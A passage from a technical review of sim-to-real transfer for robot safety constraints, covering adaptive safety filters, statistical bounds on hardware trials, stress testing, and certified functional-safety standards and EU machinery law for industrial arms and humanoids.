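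The arm had to reach four targets, and the team adapted the policy to one target at a time, with 100 practice runs for each. When the team trained the policy only for reward, the arm sped up, overshot the target and hit its joint limits, and further training did not fix this. With the cost limit, the adapted policy became safer than the transferred one, partly because the arm slowed down near the target or stayed away from targets close to a joint limit. Without the penalty on forgetting, the policy adapted faster but did worse on the other targets. Only the version with both the cost limit and the penalty improved the combined score over all four targets.

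In a second task, the arm had to move its gripper to a small box and grasp it. The success rate on the real robot rose from 20 to 60 per cent after adaptation, and the collision cost fell to zero. These figures come from five training runs, and the success rates probably represent one and three successful grasps, so the improvement could be due to chance.

Josifovski and colleagues assume that the real conditions lie within the ranges used in simulation, and their method can't detect when this assumption is wrong. Reaching a joint limit set in software only ends a practice run. The same approach would be much harder to justify for a humanoid, because it would have to fall each time it learned something about falling.

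### Delay before the estimate changes

An estimate based on recent motion averages over the past few moments, so it is wrong just after a change. Suppose the slow robot is at the edge of what its filter allows when its drift towards the wall jumps from 0.03 to 0.1 m/s. If the robot averages its drift over the last two seconds, it ends up 2 cm past the limit before the estimate catches up. If it averages over 0.1 s, it stays 0.7 cm inside the limit.

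But a short window is more sensitive to noise. If each position reading has a random error of about 1 cm, the drift estimated over 0.1 s is off by about 0.14 m/s, which is more than the drift. Over two seconds, the error is only 0.007 m/s. The drone with the bank of models could use a window of three steps because motion capture tracked it precisely.

The quadruped's disturbance bound reacts slowly for the same reason. Suppose a robot that had been tracking its commands perfectly begins to slide at 1 m/s. With the settings of Lin and colleagues, the estimated bound is 0.08 m/s after half a second, 0.36 m/s after one second and 0.96 m/s after two, by which time the robot has slid two metres. The calibration offset of 0.49 m and any disturbance already in the estimate offer some protection in the meantime, but a robot that reaches the oil close to an obstacle may have no time to adapt.

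Learning also adds a delay. The simulated filter in *Neural Barriers* needed about ten seconds of data before its error bounds reached the intended coverage.

### Updates that loosen the constraint too early

An update can also make the filter less safe than no update at all. After ten minutes on carpet, a robot may estimate that its model has almost no error and shrink its margin, just before it reaches polished tile. A simple protection is to let new data tighten the constraint immediately but loosen it only once there is enough evidence. The certified margins of Trakas and colleagues follow the loosening part of this rule.

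*Neural Barriers* similarly uses a filter that is cautious while the error bound is wide and relaxes as the bound narrows. On the real drone, the network began training only after at least 500 measurements (about 4 seconds) in one version and 2,400 (about 20 seconds) in another.

Keeping several plausible models also helps keep the filter from loosening too early. In simulations by AL-Sunni and colleagues, the drone's closest approach to an obstacle had a median of 16.7 cm when the filter used only the best model, 21.0 cm with a small tolerance for other models, and 26.7 cm with a larger one. When recent motion does not clearly favour one model, the filter keeps more of them and becomes more cautious.

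These rules cannot help if the robot's recent motion contains no sign of the danger. A robot driving gently moves the same way on carpet and tile, so even a lot of data from gentle driving does not show how well it will brake in an emergency.

### Too little data near the edge

A working filter makes this problem worse because it keeps the robot away from the states where the filter's errors matter most. Castañeda and colleagues address this by testing the safe action early. Even when the car ahead is still far away, their simulated car checks how uncertain it is about its response to braking. If the uncertainty is too large, it brakes briefly and measures the result, so that it has the data before it needs them. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025), the robot explores only once the filter has no admissible action. The paper proves that the robot will very probably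 gather enough data before it leaves the safe set.

Engineers can also let the robot approach the safety limit gradually, over several trials. In the version of *Neural Barriers* that learns between flights, the drone first flew for 150 seconds under the worst-case filter. The network trained on data from that flight, and the corrected filter then controlled a second flight of the same length, which supplied data for further training. If the error bound holds, each flight can safely go somewhat closer to the obstacles than the last. But *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) warns that a filter still in training may produce unsafe trajectories, and instead trains its filter on existing recordings of safe and unsafe runs.

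Examples of failure can also come from a model. *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* (2022) simulates what would happen next when the system nears a safety limit, and adds the simulated violations to the training data while the real system stays safe. This supplies plenty of examples beyond the limit, but if the model has the wrong friction, they put the limit in the wrong place. A short test brake on each new floor would provide less data but would measure the real friction.

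## How many hardware tests does it take to trust a transferred constraint?

A robot that completes ten hardware runs without a failure could still fail in one run out of four. If it fails with probability $p$ in each run, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ clean runs:

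$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For 30 trials or more, the bound is close to $3/n$, so 299 clean trials give a bound of about 1 per cent. That may not be low enough for the owner of a delivery robot that makes 100 trips a day, because a robot failing at that rate would fail about once a day.

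One failure in ten trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 26 to 39 per cent. A single failure also raises the number of trials needed to show a rate below 1 per cent from 299 to 473. Even a robot that meets the 1 per cent target, failing on average once in 200 runs, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the usual number of trials per setting at 10 to 60, because people have to reset the scene each time and large policies run slowly. The delivery robot with a learned barrier reached its goal in all 10 trials, which shows only that its failure rate is probably below 26 per cent. SPiDR's five trials on a race car and ten on a quadruped compared average costs, which can take fewer trials than ruling out a rare failure. In one of the few longer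 tests, the robot hand with motion capture and the filter did not drop the lightbulb in 300 goals, just enough for the 1 per cent bound if successive goals count as independent trials.

Ten trials of each system can settle a comparison when the difference is large. On the oiled tarp, the quadruped collided in 1 of 10 trials with one shield and 8 of 10 with the other. The exact 95 per cent confidence intervals are 0.3 to 45 per cent and 44 to 97 per cent, so they hardly overlap. The trials show which shield is safer on that course, but the better one could still have a collision rate above 40 per cent. Detecting a small difference takes far more trials, about 2,300 of each system for an 80 per cent chance of telling a 1 per cent failure rate from a 2 per cent one.

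### A test plan in five stages

Few teams can afford 299 unprotected runs with an unproven filter, so it makes sense to look for faults first where failures are cheap.

| Stage | What to measure | When to stop and go back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of hardware logs through the filter | Prediction errors, missed alarms, time from alarm to failure | An error exceeds the disturbance bound, or an alarm comes too late for the fallback |
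| Second simulator | Failure rate and smallest $h$ over thousands of runs | The failure rate exceeds the target |
| Filter on the robot, without authority | False alarms per hour, computing delay | The filter skips checks, or alarms more often than the task can bear |
| Tethered or padded robot at low speed, filter in control | Smallest real margin, timing and success of interventions | The tether goes tight, the padding takes a hit, or $h$ drops below zero |
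| Higher speeds, other loads and surfaces | The same, separately for each condition | Any failure, or a margin that shrinks faster than predicted |

In a replay test, engineers feed recorded sensor readings to the filter without sending its output to the robot. They can then compare each predicted state with the state the robot actually reached. They should also check the timing of the alarms. A robot that drives at a wall at 2 m/s and has a delay of 0.1 s needs 0.7 m to stop, so an alarm 0.3 s before impact, at 0.6 m, is correct but too late to prevent a collision. A replay cannot show whether an intervention would have worked, because the log contains only the actions the robot took.

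Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, show why testing in a second simulator takes many runs. They ran a small wheeled robot 1,000 times from the same starting point in Gazebo, a simulator whose runs vary at random. The controller allowed for a gap between its own model and Gazebo, but they had measured that gap as if it were the same in every run. The robot collided in 44 runs. A test of ten runs would have shown no collisions 64 per cent of the time. They then designed a controller that allows for the randomness. Its guarantee covers the simulator and assumes that the simulator is close to reality.

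In a test without authority, the filter computes decisions that never reach the motors while an operator or a proven controller drives the robot. At 20 checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per check produces 72 false alarms an hour.

Missed alarms are harder to measure, since a careful operator prevents most failures and cuts the others short. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested monitors that read the internal signals of a policy's network. It scored them by the chance that a monitor rates a random failed attempt above a random successful one, where 0.5 is guessing. Trained on equally few episodes, the monitors reached a median of 0.86 to 1.00 in simulation but 0.70 and 0.60 on two real tasks. The paper attributes the difference to how much of each failure the data contain. Simulated attempts ran to the step limit, so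 about 65 per cent of the frames in a failed attempt came after the failure began. On the robot, the operator stopped early, so only 9 to 14 per cent of the frames, or about two seconds, came after that point.

This stage is also the time to choose between more false alarms and more missed failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a score for unfamiliar observations with a score for uncertain actions. When both scores had to cross their thresholds to raise an alarm, the method had far fewer false alarms and still predicted 91 per cent of failures. Raising an alarm when either score crosses its threshold gives earlier warnings and misses fewer failures, and the paper suggests this option for robots that could endanger people or damage expensive items.

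**Tethered or padded robot.** Here the fallback policy acts on the hardware for the first time. Low speed limits the damage but also makes errors harder to detect. The braking error that adds 50 cm to the stopping distance at 2 m/s adds only 3 cm at 0.5 m/s. A run in which the tether pulls tight should count as a failure, because the tether is then carrying part of the robot's weight.

Testing three speeds, three payloads and three floors means 27 combinations, and running 299 trials of each would take 8,073 trials. Engineers therefore have to concentrate on the combinations that looked worst in the earlier stages and limit the robot to conditions they have tested. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) found that the gap between simulator and hardware differed between environments, which is a good reason to measure it again on each new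 surface.

Any change to the policy, filter or threshold restarts the count of failure-free trials. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a filter, each with a failure rate just above 1 per cent, and gives each one 299 trials. Each version has almost a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. Running a new set of trials on the chosen version avoids this problem.

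### Exact intervals and sequential tests

The bounds at the start of this section are exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) intervals, which assume that the trials are independent and share one failure rate. If all 299 trials took place on carpet, the bound holds only for carpet. A heavier payload changes the failure rate immediately. Wear on the feet or tyres changes it gradually, so the early trials were run on a robot in better condition than the one now in use.

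The engineer must also fix the number of trials in advance. Snyder and colleagues warn against the common habit of adding trials when a test gives no clear result, then testing again. Each repeat increases the risk of a false finding, which reaches about 14 per cent after five tests of the accumulating data at the usual 5 per cent level.

Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. In the classic version, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the engineer names an acceptable failure rate, say 1 per cent, and an unacceptable one, say 5 per cent. After $n$ trials with $k$ failures, the evidence for the unacceptable rate is

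$$\ln R=k\ln\frac{0.05}{0.01}+(n-k)\ln\frac{0.95}{0.99}$$

For error rates of about 5 per cent, the robot passes when $\ln R$ reaches $-2.94$ and fails when it reaches $2.94$. A robot with no failures passes after 72 trials, and each failure adds about 39 more. A robot that fails twice in the first eight trials fails the test. A fixed plan that requires 59 trials without a failure also shows that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, but a robot with the acceptable failure rate of 1 per cent would pass it only 55 per cent of the time.

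Snyder and colleagues built a sequential test for comparing two policies. After each pair of trials, the test either identifies the better policy or continues with another pair, up to a limit set beforehand. If the policies are too close to separate within that limit, the test ends without a result. It needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than the best earlier methods. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to ranking several policies. It moves the permitted risk of error between comparisons as results come in, which takes fewer trials than splitting the risk equally from the start.

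Pass-or-fail results also discard information. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses graded scores in sequential comparisons and reports needing up to 50 per cent fewer trials on hardware and up to 70 per cent fewer in simulation. For a safety constraint, the smallest margin in each run would be a natural score, because it separates a near miss from a comfortable pass. The failure count is still needed, because a policy with a good average margin may still hit something once in a hundred runs.

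The order of trials matters when testing can stop early. If a team tests the robot on an easy floor first, the test may end before the robot reaches a difficult one, so the team should draw the conditions at random.

### Conformal thresholds after a change

A conformal threshold's error rate holds only if new cases are exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the order of all the cases together carries no information. A robot calibrated with an empty gripper breaks this assumption when it picks up a load.

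*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) aimed for 90 per cent coverage in conditions unlike those used for calibration and fell short in nearly all cases. A robust version of the method, which tolerates a limited shift in the data, also fell short. For a 90 per cent target, the shift has to stay below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the measured shift was larger every time, even for data that were supposed to come from unchanged conditions.

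Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, recalibrate while the robot works. Their software observes a quantity that explains the shift, such as traffic density, and a generative model produces synthetic data for that value. They tested the method only in a simulator. It requires the robot to observe what has changed, which is hard when the change is in friction.

### Spending the hardware trials on the simulator

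Another approach uses hardware to measure the simulator's error and leaves most of the safety testing to simulation. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, sent robots to random places, gave them random commands and recorded how far each one ended up from where a unicycle model predicted. With confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$, a new gap has probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ of being no larger than the largest of the $N$ recorded gaps. This is the clean-trial formula with "no larger gap" in place of "no failure".

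Akella and colleagues used 600 measurements on small wheeled robots to estimate a gap between simulation and hardware that covers 99.5 per cent of steps. For a quadruped, they used 100 measurements to estimate a gap that covers 97 per cent. They then looked for controllers that stayed safe in simulation under random errors of up to that size, and accepted only those with a safety rate of at least 99 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. On hardware, the wheeled robots completed 40 randomized runs and the quadruped completed 10, all without a collision.

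The two probabilities do not combine into a guarantee for a whole run. The quadruped's 97 per cent applies to a single step of 0.1 s. If errors in successive steps were independent, all 200 steps would stay within the measured gap in only 0.2 per cent of runs. An error outside the gap need not cause a collision, so the controller could be much safer than this suggests. The direct evidence comes from the runs without failures, which put the failure rate below 7.2 per cent for the wheeled robots and below 26 per cent for the quadruped.

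### Sim-to-Lab-to-Real and PAC-Bayes bounds

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) added a training stage, called Lab, between ordinary simulation and deployment. A quadruped had to reach a target indoors using colour images, without a map or depth readings. It trained first in 500 simulated rooms with random furniture, then in 1,000 realistic room layouts during the Lab stage.

A reachability critic with a backup policy shielded the robot during Lab training. In the realistic rooms, this shielding reduced safety violations during training by 20 to 25 per cent compared with earlier methods.

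Lab training also produced a PAC-Bayes bound, a lower limit on how well randomly drawn policies will do, on average, in new environments. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the bound may be wrong with a small probability $\delta$. The "Bayes" part refers to two distributions over policies: a prior $P_0$, which the team fixes before Lab training, and a posterior $P$, which it tunes on the $N$ Lab environments. The bound is

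$$R_{\text{new}}(P)\;\ge\;R_{\text{Lab}}(P)-\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt N}{\delta}}{2N}}$$

where $R$ is the average score between 0 and 1, such as the share of safe runs. The term $\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)$ grows as tuning moves the policies away from the prior, so fitting the Lab rooms too closely lowers the bound. With $\delta=0.01$ and no tuning at all, the formula subtracts 0.19 for 100 environments and 0.07 for 1,000.

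The hardware test used a Ghost Robotics Spirit in ten places in a university building, with three runs in each. The table gives the results and the bounds, which come from a slightly tighter version of the formula.

| Outcome | Guaranteed minimum | New simulated rooms | Real rooms, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target reached safely, with shield | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| No collision, with shield | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |
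| No collision, without shield | 30.4% | 36.7% | 43.3% |

The hardware results were above the bound in every row, and the shield made a large difference to both the results and the bound. But the hardware test could not have detected a moderate failure of the bound. Four collisions in 30 runs are consistent with a true collision rate anywhere from 4 to 31 per cent, and the bound allows up to 29 per cent. The runs were also not fully independent, so they are weaker evidence than runs in 30 separate rooms would have been. All three unfinished runs came from one room, where the backup policy kept steering the robot away from the middle.

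The theorem assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the Lab environments, which were simulated, so the proof covers only new simulated rooms. Hsu and colleagues chose real places that resembled those rooms and matched the simulated camera and dynamics to the robot, but the guarantee still wouldn't cover polished floors or worn robot feet. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* separates formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and the study has a proof for simulation and a small experiment on hardware.

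More environments would tighten the bound. In a simpler set of simulated rooms, using 1,000 Lab environments instead of 100 raised the guaranteed safety rate from 79.3 to 91.1 per cent, while the actual rate stayed at 95.4 per cent. If the Lab rooms were real, the proof would cover hardware directly, but the method needs at least a few hundred rooms. Hsu and colleagues expect only companies with large test facilities to manage that.

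### Pairing real trials with simulated ones

Later work has tried to close the remaining gap with fewer real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number of real trials, repeat each one in simulation and use the differences to correct a much larger simulated test. In its simplest form, the estimate is

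$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

where $Y_i$ is the result of a real trial, $f_i$ the result of its simulated copy, and $f_j$ the results of the $N$ additional simulations. Suppose 10,000 simulated runs have a failure rate of 2 per cent. In 100 paired trials, the real robot fails 5 times and the simulated one twice. The corrected estimate is $2+(5-2)=5$ per cent.

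Badithela and colleagues tested a real robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For one policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and using simulation reduced the number of hardware trials needed by over 25 per cent. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20 per cent. When they restricted the second policy to easier starting positions, the correlation dropped to about $-0.05$ and simulation gave no benefit.

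The simulations help only if the differences $Y_i-f_i$ vary less than the real results do. If real and simulated results vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5. Safety violations may not reach that level, since their correlation was only 0.09 in the earlier comparison of simulated and real arms. A method that cuts the trials needed to measure success by a quarter may therefore not cut the trials needed to measure safety. A new floor or a worn gripper also changes the differences, which makes the correction out of date until the team runs new paired trials.

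*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) estimates real performance with the help of simulators that do not need to match reality closely. Before each real trial, a bank of randomized simulators predicts whether the score will be above or below the running estimate, and a stronger prediction gives the trial more weight. The paper proves that this beats a plain average only if the weighting reduces variance by more than the square of any bias it introduces. That bias could be dangerous when failures are rare, because if the strong predictions are mostly for safe trials, failures get too little weight and the estimated failure rate is too low.

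### What deliberate stress tests can measure

Random trials usually miss rare failures, so engineers also look for failures deliberately. *ROBOGATE* (2026) samples combinations of conditions such as friction and mass, then concentrates on the region where success turns into failure. This maps the boundary, whereas a search for the single worst case would return one point. Engineers can use such a map to choose the floors and loads for the last stage of hardware testing.

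Suppose a robot spends 1 per cent of its working time on wet floors, where it falls in 20 per cent of runs, and falls in 0.1 per cent of runs elsewhere. Its everyday failure rate is

$$0.01\times0.20+0.99\times0.001\approx0.3\%$$

Random testing takes about 330 runs on average to produce the first fall, while testing on wet floors takes about five. But the 20 per cent fall rate on wet floors is nearly 70 times the everyday rate, so it overstates how often the robot would fall in ordinary use. For the same reason, the gameplay filter's poor result against an adversary trained to defeat it does not show how often a robot would fall at work.

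Importance sampling converts stress-test results into an everyday failure rate by weighting each trial by its condition's share of real use, divided by that condition's share of the tests. Suppose wet floors make up 1 per cent of a robot's work. If 100 trials on wet floors produce 20 falls and 100 on ordinary floors produce none, the weighted estimate is 0.2 per cent. However, 100 clean trials on ordinary floors still allow a failure rate of up to 3 per cent there, so the test cannot rule out an everyday rate of about 3 per cent, ten times the true rate of 0.3 per cent. The weights also have to be right. If wet floors actually make up 5 per cent of the work, the same 200 trials give an estimate of 1 per cent.

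## When must certified hardware protection take over from a learned constraint?

Whether certified hardware protection must take over depends mainly on who could get hurt if the learned constraint fails. A learned filter that prevents half of a robot hand's drops is useful when the object is a rubber duck, but a worker whom an arm could strike needs protection that still works when the policy, the filter and the simulator are all wrong. Industrial robots provide this through certified safety functions. Each function is narrow, such as stopping the arm when someone opens a gate, and an assessment under a functional safety standard establishes how reliable it is.

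### What certification adds

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A learned filter could fit that definition, but it usually has not been assessed as a safety function.

The specification for a gate's protective stop, for example, is simply that the arm stops within a stated time after the gate opens. In a typical design, two separate channels read the gate switch, and either can stop the motors on its own. If a wire breaks or the channels disagree, the arm stops. Engineers calculate how often hardware faults could defeat the function, then test it by deliberately introducing faults. The task controller is not involved, so the arm stops regardless of what the policy commands.

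A learned filter may enforce $V\ge0$, where $V$ is a network that nobody can check state by state. The filter often shares a computer, a camera and a state estimate with the task policy. Running it on two processors would detect a faulty chip but not an error in the network itself, because both copies would compute the same wrong value.

ISO 13849 grades the reliability of a machine's safety functions in performance levels (PL), from a to e. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 62061, its counterpart for machinery, use safety integrity levels (SIL) instead.

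| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Equivalent in continuous operation | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | One in 1.1 years | None |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | One in 11 years | 1 |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | One in 38 years | 1 |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | One in 114 years | 2 |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | One in 1,140 years | 3 |

Engineers calculate the failure rate for PL d from component data, the share of faults that self-tests detect, and the chance that one cause disables both channels. They don't demonstrate it by running robots because, by the rule for clean trials, that would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years. Programming errors have no meaningful rate per hour, so the standards control them with rules on how to write, review and test the software. Those rules are hard to apply to a neural network because reviewers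 can't read its weights line by line. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

A performance level describes only whether the function does what its specification requires. A PL d monitor set to 1 m/s will reliably enforce that limit, even where the highest safe speed is 0.3 m/s.

### Stops, limits and contact forces

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2011 edition required performance level (PL) d for every safety-related control function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 revision largely drops this rule and gives each function its own default level. Designers can depart from the default if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

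| Function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous functions when a person presses a button | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Ends the hazards that a protective device, such as a gate or scanner, is meant to control | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop when the operator releases a hand-held switch | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the speed at or below a set limit of at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

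The emergency stop probably has the lowest default because it is only a backup. The Machinery Regulation forbids using it as a substitute for other safeguards. The stop also depends on someone noticing the danger in time. If the operator takes a second to react and press the button, an arm moving at 1 m/s has already travelled a metre.

Part 1 of the revised standard (ISO, 2025) also lists functions that monitor speed and standstill, confine the robot to a set space, and limit its stopping time and distance. A stopping-distance limit has much the same purpose as the barrier function for the robot in front of a wall, since both ensure that the robot can brake within the space it has. But the certified function runs on assessed hardware and uses braking figures from the actual machine.

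Two further functions let people work near a robot without a fence. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as someone approaches. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps the force below the level that causes injury. IBF Solutions distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that only pushes it away. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification that the revision absorbed, allowed 140 N on a clamped hand and 280 N for a brief push.

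A force limit alone does not protect against sharp objects, so the standard also limits pressure. A force of 20 N spread over 10 cm² of padding produces 2 N/cm², but the same force on a 4 mm² screwdriver tip produces 500 N/cm². For this reason, ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Only a complete application, including the tool and the task, can be validated as collaborative. Engineers also have to measure the forces on the real machine, because a simulator with the wrong contact stiffness gives the wrong peak force.

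### A worked separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring has to stop the robot before a walking person can reach it. The required distance is

$$S=v_h\,(T_r+T_s)+v_r\,T_r+B+C$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $T_r$ the reaction time of the sensors and controls, $T_s$ the stopping time, and $B$ the braking distance. $C$ allows for sensing error and for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it. Take a person at 1.6 m/s, a robot at 1.0 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s, a stopping time of 0.4 s, a braking distance of 0.2 m, and 0.2 m for intrusion and sensing error:

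$$S=1.6\times0.5+1.0\times0.1+0.2+0.2=1.3\text{ m}$$

The person's movement accounts for 0.8 m of the required distance, so slowing the robot helps mostly by shortening its stopping time. At 0.25 m/s with the same brakes, the stopping time drops to 0.1 s and the required distance to 0.56 m.

The formula gives the correct separation only if $T_s$ and $B$ are accurate. Suppose they came from a simulator, and the real arm, carrying a heavy part, takes twice the time and distance to stop. The correct separation is then 2.14 m. If the system still uses 1.3 m, the person reaches the arm while it is moving at about 0.44 m/s, even with perfect sensing. This could happen even if the monitor meets PL d and works exactly as specified.

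ISO's requirements include a method for measuring stopping time and distance, set out in a normative annex. Engineers should measure both with the heaviest load, at the highest permitted speed and with the arm extended, and repeat the test as the brakes wear. This takes far fewer trials than validating a learned filter, because engineers measure two numbers instead of checking a network's output in thousands of situations.

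### Drops and falls

Certified functions monitor quantities such as speed, position, force and the distance to a person. An object can slip from a robot's fingers without changing any of these. The hand that dropped a wineglass could have stayed within every limit on joint speed and torque.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that no piece held by a machine fall or be ejected, even when the power fails. A factory gripper can meet this requirement with a spring that keeps the jaws shut. A sixteen-joint hand that turns an object between its fingers has no equivalent, because it holds the object only while the policy keeps adjusting its grip. Cutting the power to such a hand could make it drop the object.

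Walking robots have the same problem with their whole bodies. Stopping an ordinary arm makes it safer, because brakes hold it in place. A humanoid stays upright only by moving, so a stop that cuts the motors can make it fall. If a robot 1.3 m tall is walking at 1 m/s and topples like a stiff pole, it takes about 0.7 s to land, and its head hits the floor at about 6 m/s. With the fall counted as part of the stop, the separation distance becomes

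$$S=1.6\times0.8+1.0\times0.1+1.3+0.2\approx2.9\text{ m}$$

A real robot may crumple and reach less far, but a distance of 1.3 m would clearly be too short.

The Machinery Regulation does not require a stop that topples the robot. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. A machine does not need an emergency stop if having one would not reduce the risk. For an operational stop, the motors may stay powered if the control system monitors the stopped condition.

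A humanoid could therefore respond to a stop command by lowering itself to the floor before the motors switch off. But this stop is safe only if the balance controller works, so the controller becomes part of the safety function. If that controller is a policy trained in simulation, the certified layer now depends on the component it was supposed to guard against. The emergency-stop monitor that Sun and colleagues trained helps choose when to stop but does not remove this dependence.

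### Standards for robots that balance

No published ISO standard yet solves this problem for industrial humanoids. The engineers' association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. Prather's slides for the standards organisation ASTM, *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, also list dynamic stability among the risks that current standards overlook.

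ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots, both legged and wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, dates the start to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, so publication before mid-2028 is unlikely.

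Even then, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it will not cover robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. A second part, on integrating the robots it does cover into an application, is to follow. In the meantime, as *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* notes, companies that deploy two-legged robots bear the risk of injury and damage from falls themselves.

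### Learned safety functions under European law

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. The EU listed the revised ISO 10218 as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, so a robot built to the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. But that listing is under the old Directive, so a manufacturer who plans to sell a robot after 20 January needs to check which standards the EU has listed under the new Regulation.

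The Regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. A team can therefore try a learned filter on such a machine without meeting these requirements, but a company that sells a robot with the same filter must meet them.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning among the products that require third-party assessment. The Regulation itself does not define that phrase. It plainly covers a filter that keeps learning on the robot, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose weights are frozen before sale. Cristal Standards (2025) argue that behaviour learned during training counts too, but this is a commentator's reading, and a manufacturer could reasonably argue the opposite. When planning a product,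 it is safer to assume that a frozen filter will need the assessment.

Filters that adapt while they run face a further obstacle, because the manufacturer has to fix the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment, and the machine may not change its own settings or rules if that could create a hazard. A filter that increases its safety margin on a slippery floor could probably comply, but reducing the margin after ten minutes on carpet without incident would be much harder to defend.

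The EU changed the rules for AI in machinery again in 2026. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the requirements for high-risk AI systems that would have applied to machines through the AI Act will move into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that they comply.

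AI in a machine counts as high-risk if the machine belongs to a category subject to third-party assessment and the AI is a safety component. The first condition applies even if the manufacturer can avoid that assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), safety components include any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a manufacturer cannot escape the rules by selling a collision filter as a convenience feature. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland, includes the UK government's view that relatively few machines currently meet both conditions.

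Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the change leaves safeguards unsettled for two years, and that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. They describe a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a person, with no record to show the driver why. EUROGIP points out that the Regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply in full, so the gap is narrower than Ståhl and Romani suggest.

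The point about records is stronger. The Regulation requires self-evolving systems to record their safety decisions and keep the data for a year, but only to demonstrate compliance to a national authority on request. It does not give the driver access to this data.

### Keeping a policy clear of the robot's own stops

A certified layer can protect people from a bad policy and still make the robot useless. If the policy keeps exceeding a limit, the robot keeps stopping, as AIREC did while lowering the mannequin. Frequent stops also tempt operators to raise the limits or bypass the protection.

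In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to insert pegs, screw in table legs and fit drawers with a UR7e, an industrial arm. They matched the simulated joint limits to the real ones except at the wrist, where they cut the range from ±360° to ±180° so that policies wouldn't learn extreme rotations that could run the real arm into its joint limits and trigger safety stops. They also put an enlarged, invisible collision shape around the wrist camera so that the policy would keep it away from the table.

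Yin and colleagues report that both changes made deployment more reliable without reducing task performance. They do not give the number of stops with and without the narrower range, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The team limited torque only on the real robot, because torque limits during training distorted the link between the policy's actions and the arm's motion and made learning worse. This protects the hardware, but the real arm can then respond more weakly than the arm did in training. To reduce contact forces, the team gradually cut the policy's vertical steps to a tenth of their original size. The controller acts like a spring between the arm and its target, so a smaller step produces a gentler push. At an assumed stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a target 2 cm below the table surface produces 20 N, and one 2 mm below it produces 2 N.

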